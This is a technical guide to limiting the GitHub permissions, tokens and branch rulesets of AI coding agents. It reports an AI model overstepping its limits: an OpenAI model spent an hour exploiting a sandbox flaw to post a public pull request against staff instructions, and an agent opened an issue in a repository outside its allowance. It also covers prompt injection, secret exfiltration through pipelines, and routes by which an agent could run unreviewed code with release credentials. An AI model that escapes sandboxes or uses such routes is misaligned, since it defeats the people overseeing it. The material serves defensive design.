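# Least-privilege design for AI agents that can write to a code repository

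## What write access to a repository lets an agent do

Least-privilege design for AI coding agents means giving an agent only the access its task needs and enforcing that limit on a server the agent does not control. An AI coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands and change code. Many now work inside a team's code repository, the shared store of a project's files and their history. On GitHub, a widely used repository host, the repository often also contains the automation that tests the code, publishes packages and deploys to cloud services, and this automation needs passwords and keys. An agent that can propose a change therefore needs little more access to publish a release.

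Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), writing that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that a program with fewer privileges does less damage by accident. They added that investigators have fewer programs to audit if someone misuses a privilege. Both reasons carry over easily to AI agents because neither depends on the program being hostile.

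The same paper gives the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a user called O'Hara could ever read a certain file. The auditor must check O'Hara's current access, then whether O'Hara can change the rule on who has access, then whether O'Hara can change who may change that rule, and so on. In a code repository, part of the rule on who may use a credential is a file in the repository, which an agent with write access may be able to edit.

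### Commits, refs and workflows

Git, the version-control system underneath GitHub, records a project as a series of commits. Each commit is a snapshot of all the files, with a long identifier (its SHA) that Git computes from the content, so a full SHA always refers to the same files. People mostly work with refs, which are named pointers to commits. The branch `main`, in full `refs/heads/main`, moves forward as people add commits. A tag such as `v1.2.0`, in full `refs/tags/v1.2.0`, usually marks a release and by convention stays on the same commit. But GitHub warns, in its guidance on secure use of its automation, that a bad actor with access to a repository can move or delete its tags.

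Pushing sends commits to the server and updates a ref there. A pull request proposes merging one branch into another, normally the default branch, and lets other people review the change first.

GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, runs workflows, which are defined in text files in the repository's `.github/workflows` directory. An event, such as a push or a new issue, starts a workflow run. Each run consists of one or more jobs, and each job is a list of steps that execute on one machine, called the runner. A step is either a script or a reusable component called an action. GitHub's own runners are fresh virtual machines. A team can also supply its own runners, but untrusted code from one job may then survive on the machine and reach later jobs.

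### Where the credentials are

A GitHub secret is an encrypted value that a workflow can use, typically a password, key or token. Administrators can store secrets at three levels, and the level determines which jobs can use them. The examples below come from GitHub's guide to least privilege for secrets, and the timing from GitHub's *Secrets reference*.

| Level | Jobs that can use the secret | When GitHub reads it | Example |
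|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Jobs in all repositories, in private and internal ones, or in a chosen list | When the run enters the queue | A Slack token that posts status updates |
| Repository | Jobs in any workflow of that repository | When the run enters the queue | A token for the project's own container images |
| Environment (a named deployment target) | Jobs that name the environment and meet its conditions | When the job starts | Separate deployment profiles for development, test and production |

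If secrets at several levels share a name, an environment secret overrides a repository secret, which overrides an organisation secret. Moving a credential into an environment does not protect it if the old copy remains at repository level, because a job that does not name the environment still gets that copy.

GitHub's secure-use guidance states that any user with write access to a repository has read access to all secrets configured in it. GitHub does not show the user the stored values, and according to GitHub's *Secrets*, GitHub Actions can read a secret only if the workflow explicitly includes it. This requirement protects against accidental exposure, but a user with write access can write a workflow that includes the secret. GitHub removes secret values from the run's logs but does not guarantee their removal, because a job can transform a value in many ways before printing it.

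### From a push to a job with credentials

GitHub's *Workflows* sets out how an event becomes a run. With the timing of secrets added, a push by an agent goes like this:

1. The agent pushes a commit to a branch or tag. The resulting event carries the commit's SHA and the name of the ref.
2. GitHub searches the `.github/workflows` directory for workflow files as they stand in that commit.
3. GitHub starts a run for every workflow whose list of triggers matches the event.
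4. GitHub reads the organisation and repository secrets as the run enters the queue. It reads environment secrets later, when a job that names the environment starts.
5. The runner executes the steps, with the secrets that the workflow file includes and with a GITHUB_TOKEN, a short-lived token that GitHub issues to each job.

Step 2 matters most. GitHub takes the workflow file from the commit that triggered the run, not from an approved copy. For pushes, GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* states that this includes workflows that haven't been merged into the default branch. Anyone who can push a commit can therefore choose which commands run and which secrets they use. Review at merge time comes too late, because the job has already run.

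GitHub's least-privilege guide describes a fictional company, MonaCorp, that keeps a separate deployment credential for production in its own environment. Unless MonaCorp also limits which branches can use that environment, someone with write access could alter a workflow on a new branch and deploy to production from there.

Blocking an agent from editing workflow files is not enough to protect secrets from it. Most workflow jobs fetch the pushed commit and run the project's build and test scripts, which the same commit can change. If an existing workflow gives a secret to such a job, the agent can still run its own code there with that secret available.

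Runs that start from an issue comment, a schedule or the `pull_request_target` event use the workflow file on the default branch, so an agent cannot supply its own version without a merge. However, untrusted text or code can still end up inside these trusted workflows. An ordinary `pull_request` run uses a trial merge of the proposed branch into its target, so proposed edits to workflow files take effect in that run.

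When an ordinary pull request comes from a fork (a copy of the repository under another account), GitHub gives the run no secrets except a read-only GITHUB_TOKEN. It applies the same restriction to Dependabot, its bot for updating dependencies. These restrictions don't apply to an agent that pushes branches to the repository itself, so by default the agent's unreviewed code runs with more authority than an outsider's.

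GitHub has begun to change these defaults. In June 2026 it introduced workflow execution protections, now generally available, which let administrators list the identities and events that may start workflows. A run that is allowed to start still follows the workflow file in its own commit. Where nobody has configured the protections, every user with write access can trigger workflows. In its March roadmap, GitHub (2026) also promised to tie secrets to particular branches or workflows and to remove the power to manage secrets from write access, with targets of three to six months for most of this work. A team should check its own settings before relying on any of these changes.

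### Pipelines as amplifiers of privilege

An agent may be able to do things through a pipeline that it cannot do directly. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, a preprint from Microsoft, calls automated build and deployment pipelines "privilege amplification" mechanisms. The agent may run in a restricted container with no credentials, while the workflows it triggers run elsewhere with production credentials, network access and permission to deploy. If the agent can both write the scripts and start the workflow, it effectively has the pipeline's authority. This requires no software vulnerability, because every component works as designed.

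Goel tested the idea with a small agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which had tools for reading and writing files, running shell commands, making web requests and running a pipeline. Goel ran each of four scenarios ten times without defences and ten times with one. In the pipeline scenario, scripts sent secrets out in all ten undefended runs and in none of the ten runs with a policy check. In another scenario, the agent followed malicious instructions planted in repository files in nine of the ten undefended runs. Filtering the content reduced that only to five.

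Goel acknowledges that these results are illustrations, not estimates of how often such failures happen, because they come from one model on synthetic tasks with ten runs per condition. Zero failures in ten runs is compatible with a true failure rate of about one in four. Still, the results suggest that removing or checking the agent's authority works much better than trying to clean up what it reads.

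### Three ways an agent does harm

An agent may make a mistake or go beyond its instructions while pursuing its task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) gives an example from a test of an internal model designed to work alone for long periods. The model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly. Staff told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit results as a pull request on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that was supposed to block outside access, then opened a pull request on the public repository.

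No attacker took part, and the model was trying to complete its assignment. Earlier models had given up on the pull request when they met the same barrier. OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but it stayed public. Other participants had already seen the method, and several later record submissions cited it. OpenAI paused internal access to the model, and later restored limited access with a monitor that follows each whole session and can stop it.

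The case also raises some doubt about Goel's analysis, which assumes that the infrastructure works correctly. Here it had a flaw, and a persistent model found it. An instruction in a prompt doesn't enforce a boundary, and a single sandbox may fail, which is a reason to limit what the credentials behind it allow.

Prompt injection is a different failure, in which the agent reads text that someone has planted in an issue, a code comment or a documentation file and treats it as an instruction. Filtering is hard because a coding agent has to read such material to do its work, and Goel notes that hostile instructions embedded in relevant context are difficult to distinguish from legitimate input. Whoever planted the text can then use the agent's access for their own purposes, even if they have no access to the repository themselves.

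Finally, someone who steals the agent's token can use its write access regardless of how the model behaves. GitHub (2026) reported in July that recent attackers had used compromised GitHub credentials to push malicious workflows, which then stole more credentials from the pipeline. In public repositories, GitHub now holds runs that it identifies as potentially malicious until a collaborator with write access approves them in a logged-in web session. The web session requirement should prevent a thief from approving their own run with a stolen API token, even though the agent's account has write access. Malicious runs that GitHub doesn't identify as suspicious are not held.

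In each of these cases, GitHub receives a request with a valid token. Better training may reduce errors, and filtering may reduce prompt injection, but neither helps once someone else has the token. Limits on what the token can do and what a push can trigger apply whatever the cause.

### A running example, and two powers to measure

In this example, 15 identities can write to a repository that publishes a package: one administrator, three maintainers, nine contributors and two bots, one of which is the AI agent. When any of them pushes a tag that starts with `v`, a release workflow builds the package and uses a release credential to upload it to a public registry. Initially, the credential is a repository secret, and no rules restrict branches or tags.

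Write access gives these identities two distinct powers. The first is to start a release job whose workflow and code reviewers have already approved, so the identity chooses only when the job runs. An agent that misuses this power publishes too early or under the wrong version number. That is embarrassing and sometimes costly, but the package contains only approved code.

The other is the power to run one's own code with the release credential. An identity with this power can publish anything under the project's name, and it can copy the credential and use it from elsewhere until someone revokes it.

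In the starting configuration, all 15 identities can both start a release and run unreviewed code with the release credential. The tag trigger doesn't separate these powers, because a tag beginning with `v` can point to any commit, including one the agent just wrote and nobody has read. GitHub takes both the release workflow and the build scripts from that commit. A team could reasonably let its agent start releases of reviewed code, but it is much harder to think of a task that requires the agent to run unreviewed code with the release credential. The administrator remains a special case under the O'Hara question, since anyone who can change the settings can regain either power.

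## Choose the agent's identity and the permissions on its token

Every request an agent sends to GitHub carries a token. The token determines which account GitHub records as the actor and what the request may do, so a team can choose both before the agent starts work. In the running example, the team has not done this yet, and the agent has write access like the nine contributors.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) shows how a convenient token can grant an agent far more access than its task needs. Its example is a coding assistant that reaches GitHub through a tool server, a program that offers GitHub's functions to a language model as tools. If the user signs in with a classic personal access token that has the broad `repo` scope, the assistant gets about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, and can use them in every repository the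 user can access. Summarising the open issues of one repository takes only two read-only tools.

### Compare the identities

The table compares seven choices. A bot account here means an ordinary GitHub user account that a team sets up for a machine. A GitHub App is a non-human identity that an administrator installs on chosen repositories.

| Identity | Token lifetime | Repositories it can change | Permissions | Account GitHub records | Do its pushes start workflows? |
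|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's login through GitHub's command-line tool | No expiry by default; eight hours, with renewal, if the developer opts in | All that the developer can change | Broad scopes | The developer | Yes |
| Classic personal access token | No expiry unless the owner sets one | All that the owner can change | Broad scopes | The owner | Yes |
| Fine-grained personal access token | Owner's choice, up to any maximum the organisation sets | Chosen repositories of one user or organisation | Separate levels for each kind of data | The owner | Yes |
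| Bot account | Depends on its token | Depends on its token | Depends on its token | The bot | Yes |
| GitHub App, acting as itself | One hour | Chosen repositories | Separate levels for each kind of data | The App | Yes |
| GITHUB_TOKEN | Until the job ends | The workflow's own repository | Separate levels, set in the workflow file | GitHub's Actions bot | No, with exceptions |
| Copilot coding agent | GitHub manages it | The repository of its task | GitHub sets them | Copilot | After a person approves, by default |

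A developer's own login is the easiest identity for an agent to use, because an agent on the developer's machine can call GitHub's command-line tool without any setup. The tool has offered expiring logins as a preview since 21 October 2026, according to Releasebot's *Github CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces GitHub's release notes. Suzuki (2026), in *GitHub CLI's New Expiring Tokens Still Leave Your Refresh Token Exposed*, welcomes the change because a leaked access token now stops working within eight hours, and says GitHub plans to make expiring logins the default. But Suzuki is concerned about the refresh token, a second credential that the tool stores and exchanges for new access tokens. Refresh tokens for apps of this type last six months (GitHub, 2026).

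Expiry protects even less against the agent itself, because the tool renews the access token whenever a command needs it. An agent that can run the tool therefore always has a working login. A short lifetime limits someone who copies the access token to another machine, but not a confused or manipulated agent on the developer's laptop.

Programs use personal access tokens as passwords. Classic tokens "are allowed to live forever" and can reach everything their owner can (GitHub, 2022). Fine-grained tokens, which GitHub introduced to replace them, divide access into more than 50 permissions, each set to none, read or write, and the owner can limit them to selected repositories. According to GitHub's guide to personal access tokens, organisation owners can require approval for each token, and any token stops working for a resource when its owner loses access to that resource.

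The same guide lists limits of fine-grained tokens that can lead people to use classic tokens instead. A developer can't use a fine-grained token to contribute to a public repository where they are not a member or are only an outside collaborator, or to access several organisations at once. So a developer whose agent sends patches to other people's open-source projects may have to give it a classic token, which also gives it access to every private repository the developer can open. In that case, a token from a bot account without access to anything private is safer than one from the developer's account.

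A bot account keeps the agent's actions separate from any person's, but its tokens have the same strengths and weaknesses as a person's. GitHub's guide recommends a GitHub App for long-lived integrations and for work on behalf of an organisation. The App exchanges a private key for installation tokens, and GitHub (2026) confirmed in October that these still expire after one hour and still carry their own permissions and list of repositories. Their new format is about 520 characters long instead of 40, so a team that searches its logs for leaked tokens by length has to update the search. The private key does not expire after an hour, and anyone who has it can request new tokens at any time, so the agent should receive only the token.

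A GitHub App can also act for a person who authorises it, and its actions then appear under that person's name. In the scheme that GitHub (2020) introduced, the App's token for that person lasts eight hours and comes with a refresh token valid for six months.

### Which pushes start workflows, and what the record shows

A push made with the GITHUB_TOKEN does not start another workflow run. GitHub made this rule to stop workflows from triggering one another endlessly. The exceptions are the `workflow_dispatch` and `repository_dispatch` events, which let a person or program start a workflow on request. All the other tokens that a team can issue start workflows normally, so some teams replace the GITHUB_TOKEN with a personal or App token when they want tests to run on a bot's changes. That replacement gives the bot the whole path from push to credentials that section 1 describes. Teams now have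 less need for it because pull requests that bots create can run their tests once someone approves, as Griffiths, a developer advocate at GitHub, noted in June 2026.

GitHub's Copilot coding agent takes an issue and returns a pull request. When it launched in 2025, GitHub let it push only to branches it had created, a limit that a team can't set through the permissions on an ordinary token. GitHub also held workflow runs on the agent's pull requests until a person with write access approved them. A team should check whether its settings still require that approval.

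The author's name in a Git commit is text supplied by the committing software, so an agent can put any name there. GitHub's own log records the account behind the token. If the agent uses a developer's token, the log shows the developer's account no matter which of them made the push, which makes an incident harder to trace. On GitHub's enterprise plan, the audit log can also identify the individual token, which helps if the agent has its own, but GitHub keeps Git events, including pushes, in that log for only seven days.

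The type of token also affects how quickly it can be revoked. GitHub (2026) lets anyone who finds a leaked personal access token submit it for revocation, even without a GitHub account. Since March, it has also accepted OAuth app tokens, App tokens that act for a user, and App refresh tokens. GitHub revokes valid tokens automatically and records this in the owner's security log. Installation tokens are not on the list, so the main protection if one leaks is that it expires within an hour.

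Some agents need a token only to pay for the model, and that token no longer has to belong to a person. The newsletter Main Branch reported in July that Copilot's command-line agent can run inside a workflow on the job's GITHUB_TOKEN with the single permission `copilot-requests: write`. In October GitHub (2026) previewed a way for agents built with its Copilot toolkit to use an App's installation token, with the organisation paying. An owner can stop the agent's access by suspending the App. A team that stored a developer's personal token for this purpose can delete it.

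### What a thief could do with a bot's token

In March 2025 an attacker obtained a personal access token belonging to the bot account that helped maintain `tj-actions/changed-files`. More than 23,000 repositories used this action to list the files a change had touched. The attacker used the bot's write access to replace the action's code and move its existing version tags to the malicious commit. Projects that referred to the action by tag then ran the new code without changing anything. The code copied secrets from the runner's memory into the build log, which anyone can read if the repository is public.

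The bot did routine maintenance on one small component. Its token was valuable because of how other people's pipelines used that component, and nobody would have seen this from the bot's task list.

A shorter token lifetime would have helped only in part. A stolen one-hour installation token is useless after it expires, but moving a set of tags takes minutes, so a thief with a fresh token has plenty of time. Moving tags also requires only ordinary write access to contents. Two boundaries besides expiry were missing. Nothing stopped the bot from moving published tags, and the projects that used the action did not pin it to a full commit SHA.

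### What write permission on contents covers

Permission names suggest narrower powers than they grant, and `contents: write` is the clearest case. Most people would describe it as permission to edit files. On GitHub it lets a token do all of the following, unless a ruleset forbids it:

- Push commits to any branch, and create, move or delete branches and tags.
- Merge one branch into another, or merge a pull request.
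- Create, edit and delete releases, including the files that users download from them.
- Send a `repository_dispatch` event, which starts any workflow on the default branch that listens for it.

For a project that distributes its software through GitHub's release page, this permission therefore lets an agent publish software. The agent can replace a download without running a workflow or using a registry credential. The permission also allows merging, so an agent that a team trusts only to propose changes has a token that can also accept them.

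Changes to workflow files are the main exception. GitHub (2020) created a separate permission for Apps to edit them, and a push that changes a file in `.github/workflows` fails without it. For a time, creating a release was a way around this, because it can also create a tag, and a tag can make a commit available for workflows to run. Since November 2023, GitHub (2023) has required the workflow permission when a release targets a commit that changes a workflow file and no branch or tag already points to that commit.

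The second half of that condition leaves a gap when a contributor has pushed a branch with an edited workflow. The head of that branch already has a ref, so the agent can create a release from it with `contents: write` alone. A tag on that commit can start the workflow, even though the agent didn't write it and no reviewer has approved it.

The table gives the permissions for six common tasks. Each token also has `metadata: read`, which covers basic facts about the repository.

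| Task | Permissions | What the same permissions also allow |
|---|---|---|
| Label an issue | `issues: write` | Opening, editing and closing issues |
| Comment on an issue or pull request | `issues: write`, or `pull_requests: write` on a pull request | Editing titles and descriptions |
| Push a branch and open a pull request | `contents: write` and `pull_requests: write` | Merging, tagging and publishing releases |
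| Edit a workflow file | `contents: write` and `workflows: write` | Running chosen commands with any secret the repository's jobs can get |
| Start a workflow by hand | `actions: write` | Rerunning and cancelling runs, disabling workflows, deleting logs |
| Publish a release | `contents: write`, and sometimes `workflows: write` | Changing the code itself |

GitHub's API reference lists the permissions each operation requires. GitHub revises these requirements, so a team should check the reference for the operations its agent uses.

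The third row matters most for a coding agent. Opening a pull request is the safest way for an agent to contribute, but it requires write access to the repository's contents, which also covers releases. An agent can avoid needing that access by pushing to a fork instead. GitHub withholds secrets from ordinary pull request runs from forks, which protects the secrets but prevents tests that need them from running.

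### The permissions to withhold

Five further permissions let an agent change the automation or the rules around it.

The `workflows` permission has no read level, since anyone who can read the repository's contents can read its workflow files. Without `workflows: write`, the agent cannot add a trigger or reference a secret that no existing workflow uses. Withholding it protects only the `.github/workflows` directory, though, so anyone with `contents: write` can still edit scripts elsewhere in the repository, including local actions that a workflow calls.

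`actions: write` lets an agent control workflow runs, so the same token can start a job and later delete its log. Read access is much safer, but it still carries some risk. Buildkite's *Read-only GitHub Actions, Variables, and Environments permissions* explains that a build company granted read access to those three areas by a customer can see run logs, configuration variables, the names of secrets but not their values, and the rules that protect deployments. An agent needs the logs to find out why a test failed, but it will also see any credential that a job printed in them in a form GitHub's masking didn't catch.

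An agent with `secrets: write` can create, replace or delete repository secrets. The permission doesn't reveal existing credentials, because GitHub never returns the stored values. But if a workflow uploads files to the team's storage account, the agent could replace the key with one for someone else's account, and the files would go there instead. `environments: write` gives the same power over a deployment environment's secrets. Changing the conditions on the environment requires `administration: write`.

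The Administration permission is enough by itself to create the O'Hara problem from section 1. *Fine-grained repository permissions*, an independent list of GitHub's permissions, says it covers settings, access, rules, visibility, transfer and deletion. A description of GitHub's tool for issuing App tokens, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, adds teams and collaborators. An agent with this permission can remove any of the limits in the following sections, so no coding task justifies granting it.

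The same independent list has two newer entries for agents. `Agent secrets` covers credentials that Copilot's coding agents use, and `Agent tasks` covers creating and managing the tasks that people assign to them. An agent whose token has write access to `Agent tasks` could ask a second agent to do something it is not allowed to do itself, so the team would have to consider the combined permissions of both agents.

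### Where permissions are too coarse

GitHub does not let you limit a token's `contents: write` permission to chosen branches or paths. The permission that allows an agent to fix a spelling mistake in the documentation also allows it to rewrite the build script, and to push to `main` as well as `agent/fix-typo`. GitHub can enforce branch and path limits on these writes only outside the token, through rulesets, which the next section covers.

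A token limited to selected repositories can still let an agent write to other public ones. According to GitHub's guide, a fine-grained token always includes read access to all public repositories. Write access is a greater risk because a public issue is a convenient place to send stolen data. Haulos, in *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access*, reports finding this problem in Airut, a system for running Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, inside a restricted network. Haulos had given the agent an App token for two repositories and placed a proxy in front of GitHub that allowed requests only to approved addresses. During a scheduled security test, Claude opened an issue in a third, public repository.

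Two boundaries failed together. The proxy could not tell from the address which repository a request concerned, because all requests to one of GitHub's two programming interfaces go to the same address. And according to Haulos, GitHub lets any authenticated account, including an App, open issues in any public repository. The third repository belonged to the same organisation as the other two, so the test alone doesn't establish that such a token can open issues in strangers' repositories. A team can check this by using its agent's token to open an issue in a public repository that the team owns under an unrelated account.

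Haulos closed the gap by making the proxy read each request, reject any that concerned a repository outside the token's list, and optionally block whole operations such as creating issues. He concedes that this adds code to maintain and more places for bugs. It is probably not worth the effort for an agent that works only on public code, since there is little to steal. It makes more sense when an agent receives both private source code and text from strangers.

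GitHub has been splitting some of its broadest permissions. Programs that keep records about build outputs used to need `contents: read` or `contents: write`, so a program that only updated such a record could also push code. In January 2026, GitHub gave these records their own permission, `artifact_metadata`, and announced that the `contents` permission would stop working for them on 3 February (*New fine-grained permission for artifact metadata is now generally available*).

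In October, GitHub (2026) separated the permission to create repositories from the administration permission. Until then, any App that created repositories could also delete and transfer them. GitHub acknowledged that administrators might therefore reject such Apps or accept the excessive access. Another new permission, `installation_repositories: write`, lets a program add a repository to an App's installation or remove it. This permission is much narrower than the administrator's token it replaces, but it still lets the program give any App in the organisation access to that repository, so a coding agent shouldn't have it.

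Once an organisation owner has approved an App that has organisation-level access, the same update lets repository administrators add it to their repositories without asking an owner. GitHub allows this because the App's organisation-level access stays the same, but the App can then reach more code. A team that approved an agent for one repository should check from time to time how many it now covers. Owners can turn this option off.

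Ten days later GitHub (2026) extended Apps to whole enterprises, with separate permissions for settings such as network allowlists, two-factor rules and enterprise rulesets. Permission to read requests to bypass a rule is now separate from permission to change the rule. These changes help administrators replace classic tokens in their own scripts, but none of them lets an administrator limit `contents: write` to particular branches or grant it for branches and tags separately.

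### The default for GITHUB_TOKEN

Until 2021, workflow authors couldn't choose the GITHUB_TOKEN's permissions. GitHub then let them set each permission in the workflow file, and let administrators choose whether files that set none would get read and write access to everything or only read access to the repository's contents (GitHub, 2021). GitHub kept the broader default until February 2023, when it described that default as "too permissive" and switched to read-only. Existing enterprises, organisations and repositories kept their settings (GitHub, 2023).

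On GitHub, new repositories in a personal account always start with a read-only token by default, but a new repository in an organisation inherits the organisation's setting, and a new organisation in an enterprise inherits the enterprise's. A repository created today can therefore still start with a broad token if its organisation dates from 2019 and nobody has changed the setting. *Default Workflow Token Permission Should Be Read Only*, guidance from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, advises organisations to set the default to read-only themselves.

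The read-only setting is also only a default. A workflow file can request more permissions, so an agent that can edit workflow files can give its job a token with write access to contents, whatever the administrator chose. The setting protects against workflows written without thought for permissions, which seem to be common. Parkinson and colleagues cite a count in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed.

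### Fixed permissions or narrower ones for each task

An agent that labels issues and fixes builds needs different permissions for each task. A single fixed token must cover both, so hostile instructions in an issue can lead the agent to push code when it should only be adding labels. The alternative is to give the agent a separate token for each task, with only the permissions that task needs.

Parkinson and colleagues doubt that it works to have the agent ask a person whenever it needs more permissions. They cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Letting the agent choose isn't reliable either. In a test they cite of 11 agents on 544 scenarios, six agents picked a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases.

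Their own proposal gives each type of permission a weight, which might be 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can get more for a limited time, within bounds that its owner sets. Before it acts, the agent sees how much of its budget each option would use. A separate program that issues the credentials enforces the budget.

The price also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. The main example is untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel for changing things or communicating outside. If φ is the share of these elements that the session already has, the price is multiplied by 1/(1 − φ), which is 1.5 for one element and 3 for two. The program refuses any request that would complete the set. Returning a permission doesn't lower φ, because whatever the agent has read is still in its context.

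The rule is stricter for coding agents than it may appear. An agent that reads strangers' issues and pushes branches to a public repository already has two elements, so the rule rightly prevents it from ever receiving the release credential. In a private repository that accepts outside bug reports, the same agent would also read confidential source code, and the rule would forbid its everyday work. The team would have to split the job between two agents or accept an exception.

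Parkinson and colleagues present a design without a working system or measurements, and say its performance is an open question. GitHub's tool for issuing App tokens inside a workflow already offers a simpler version. It takes a level for each permission, limits the token to the current repository by default, and revokes it when the job ends. A team can define one set of permissions for handling issues and another for writing code, and let the software that starts the agent pick the set based on the type of task. The agent must not pick the set itself, because text it has read could influence the choice. Two or three sets are enough for most teams. With many more, people will start to give every task the largest set because a run once failed without it.

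A stricter arrangement for handling issues gives the agent no write permission and has a separate job make its changes, which is the default in GitHub's Agentic Workflows.

### The token for the running example

The agent in the running example writes code, opens pull requests and investigates failed tests. A GitHub App suits it better than a bot account with a personal token, because the token expires within an hour and the record shows the agent's own name. The GITHUB_TOKEN would be narrower still, but someone would have to approve each test run on the agent's pull requests, and the agent would have to work inside a workflow job. The App's token looks like this:

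```
repositories:    the package's repository only
lifetime:        one hour
metadata:        read
contents:        write
pull_requests:   write
issues:          read
actions:         read
everything else: none
```

The agent can answer reviewers on its own pull requests with `pull_requests: write`, so it needs only read access to issues. `actions: read` lets the agent read the test logs. A team whose logs contain anything sensitive can leave it out and pass the relevant error messages to the agent instead. The token has no permission to post commit statuses or check results, because an agent with that permission could report its own tests as passed.

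This agent can no longer edit workflow files, as it could in the starting configuration. It also cannot replace secrets or change the repository's settings. Anyone who steals its token can change only one repository, for at most an hour.

But the two counts from section 1 stay at 15. The agent can still start a release, because `contents: write` lets it push a tag that begins with `v`. It can still run unreviewed code with the release credential by changing the build script in a commit and tagging that commit. A token that can push a branch can also push that tag, so the team needs a rule on the refs.

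## Limit which branches the agent can change

On GitHub, a team can limit which branches an agent can change by using a ruleset, which the server checks on every change to a branch it targets. The check applies whatever permissions the token has, so an agent with `contents: write` doesn't have to be able to write to every branch. Tags need a separate ruleset.

Public repositories can use rulesets on GitHub's free plan, but private ones need a paid plan, according to GitHub's *About rulesets*. In a private repository on the free plan, nothing on the server stops an agent with `contents: write` from pushing to `main`.

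### How GitHub evaluates a ruleset

When an identity tries to create, update or delete a branch, GitHub in effect does the following:

1. It finds every active ruleset whose target patterns match the branch's name.
2. It sets aside any ruleset that the identity is allowed to bypass.
3. It combines the rules in the remaining rulesets. If two of them set the same rule differently, the stricter version applies.
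4. It refuses the change if the change breaks any of these rules.

No ruleset has priority over another, so adding one can only tighten the limits. For example, if one ruleset requires two approvals and another requires three, a pull request needs three. An administrator of a single repository therefore can't loosen an organisation-wide ruleset by writing a more permissive one.

The patterns in step 1 are easy to get wrong because the `*` wildcard doesn't match a slash. `release/*` covers `release/2.0` but not `release/2.0/hotfix`, while `release/**/*` covers both. A ruleset can also include all branches and then exclude some by pattern. This is safer for containing an agent because if an exclusion is too narrow, the agent can't push to a branch it was supposed to have, and someone will notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a list of protected branches leaves one of them open.

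The bypass list in step 2 belongs to one ruleset, so an identity on it must still obey all the others. In *GitHub Rulesets Compatibility*, Mergify therefore asks teams to add its bot, which merges pull requests, to the bypass list of every ruleset on the branches it handles. How many rules an identity can skip through one bypass list depends on how the team has grouped its rules.

GitHub's *Creating rulesets for a repository* explains that a bypass list can contain roles, teams, GitHub Apps and Dependabot. Since May 2026, administrators have also been able to add individual users and service accounts to a repository's rulesets (GitHub (2026)). A bypass has one of three modes:

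- **Always allow** lets the identity push or merge without meeting the rules. GitHub records each use as a bypass.
- **For pull requests only** requires the identity to open a pull request, which it may then merge without meeting the other rules.
- **Exempt** means that GitHub skips the ruleset for this identity and records no bypass.

GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) recommends the exempt mode for "trusted, high-volume automation". A coding agent is high-volume, but it is hard to trust fully because text planted in an issue can change what it does. Exempting the agent removes both the branch restriction and the record that the agent bypassed it.

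### Branch protection rules and administrators

Many repositories still use branch protection rules, an older system whose most important difference from rulesets here is how it treats administrators. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a branch protection rule doesn't apply to people with admin permissions by default. Someone has to turn on "Do not allow bypassing the above settings" to include them. A ruleset applies to administrators unless they are on its bypass list. An agent using an administrator's login is therefore exempt from a branch protection rule by default, but not from a ruleset with an empty bypass list.

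Administrators can still edit or disable a ruleset, so the O'Hara question from section 1 remains. But they have to change the settings first, which is harder to do by accident than pushing to `main`.

Only one branch protection rule can apply to a branch at a time, and GitHub acknowledges that it can be hard to tell which one applies when several match. Anyone with read access to a repository can view its active rulesets, so contributors can check the limits themselves.

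Rulesets and the old rules work together, and the stricter requirement applies, so a team can add rulesets before it removes its old rules. WordPress' *Transitioning To Rulesets In The Gutenberg Repository* (2026) reports that the Gutenberg project, which develops WordPress's editor, converted all its rules on 8 July 2026 to fix a broken step in its automation. Griffiths's list of October's changes includes a GitHub tool for converting rules in bulk. After a conversion, a team should check who is on each new ruleset's bypass list.

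### What each rule stops

The table, based on GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, covers the rules that matter most for an agent. GitHub turns on the rules against deletion and force pushes by default.

| Rule | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict creations | Creating a branch with a matching name | Pushing to matching branches that already exist |
| Restrict updates | Pushing to matching branches | Creating new ones |
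| Restrict deletions | Deleting matching branches | Changing their contents |
| Block force pushes | Replacing a branch's history | Adding ordinary commits |
| Require a pull request | Pushing directly to the branch | Merging a pull request that nobody has approved |
| Require approvals | Merging with too few approvals | Adding commits after the approval |
| Dismiss stale approvals | Using an old approval for changed code | Pushing to someone else's pull request and then approving it |
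| Require approval of the latest push | Being the only one to approve one's own last push | Relying on older approvals for the rest of the required number |
| Require code owners' review | Merging changes to owned files without an owner's approval | Running the changed files before the merge |
| Restrict who can dismiss reviews | Clearing another reviewer's objection | Merging changes to which nobody has objected |

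Requiring a pull request does little by itself, because the agent can use its token to open a pull request and then merge its own code into `main`.

Even when approval is required, the agent can push another commit after a reviewer approves a harmless change but before anyone merges it. If the team sets GitHub to dismiss stale approvals, GitHub withdraws the approval when the difference between the branches no longer matches the one the reviewer saw.

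Dismissing old approvals doesn't help when a developer adds a commit to the agent's branch and then approves the pull request. The approval is new, and the developer isn't the pull request's author, so nobody else has to read the developer's commit. A team can prevent this by requiring someone other than the person who pushed last to approve the latest push. GitHub presents that rule as a compromise for teams that don't want to dismiss every old approval, and says dismissing them is safer against hijacked pull requests. An agent's branch often has commits from both the agent and a person, so a team should use both rules.

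### Code owners for workflow files

A CODEOWNERS file assigns people or teams to paths in the repository. On its own, it only determines whom GitHub asks for a review. If an administrator also requires code owners' approval, GitHub blocks a merge until an owner of each changed file has approved.

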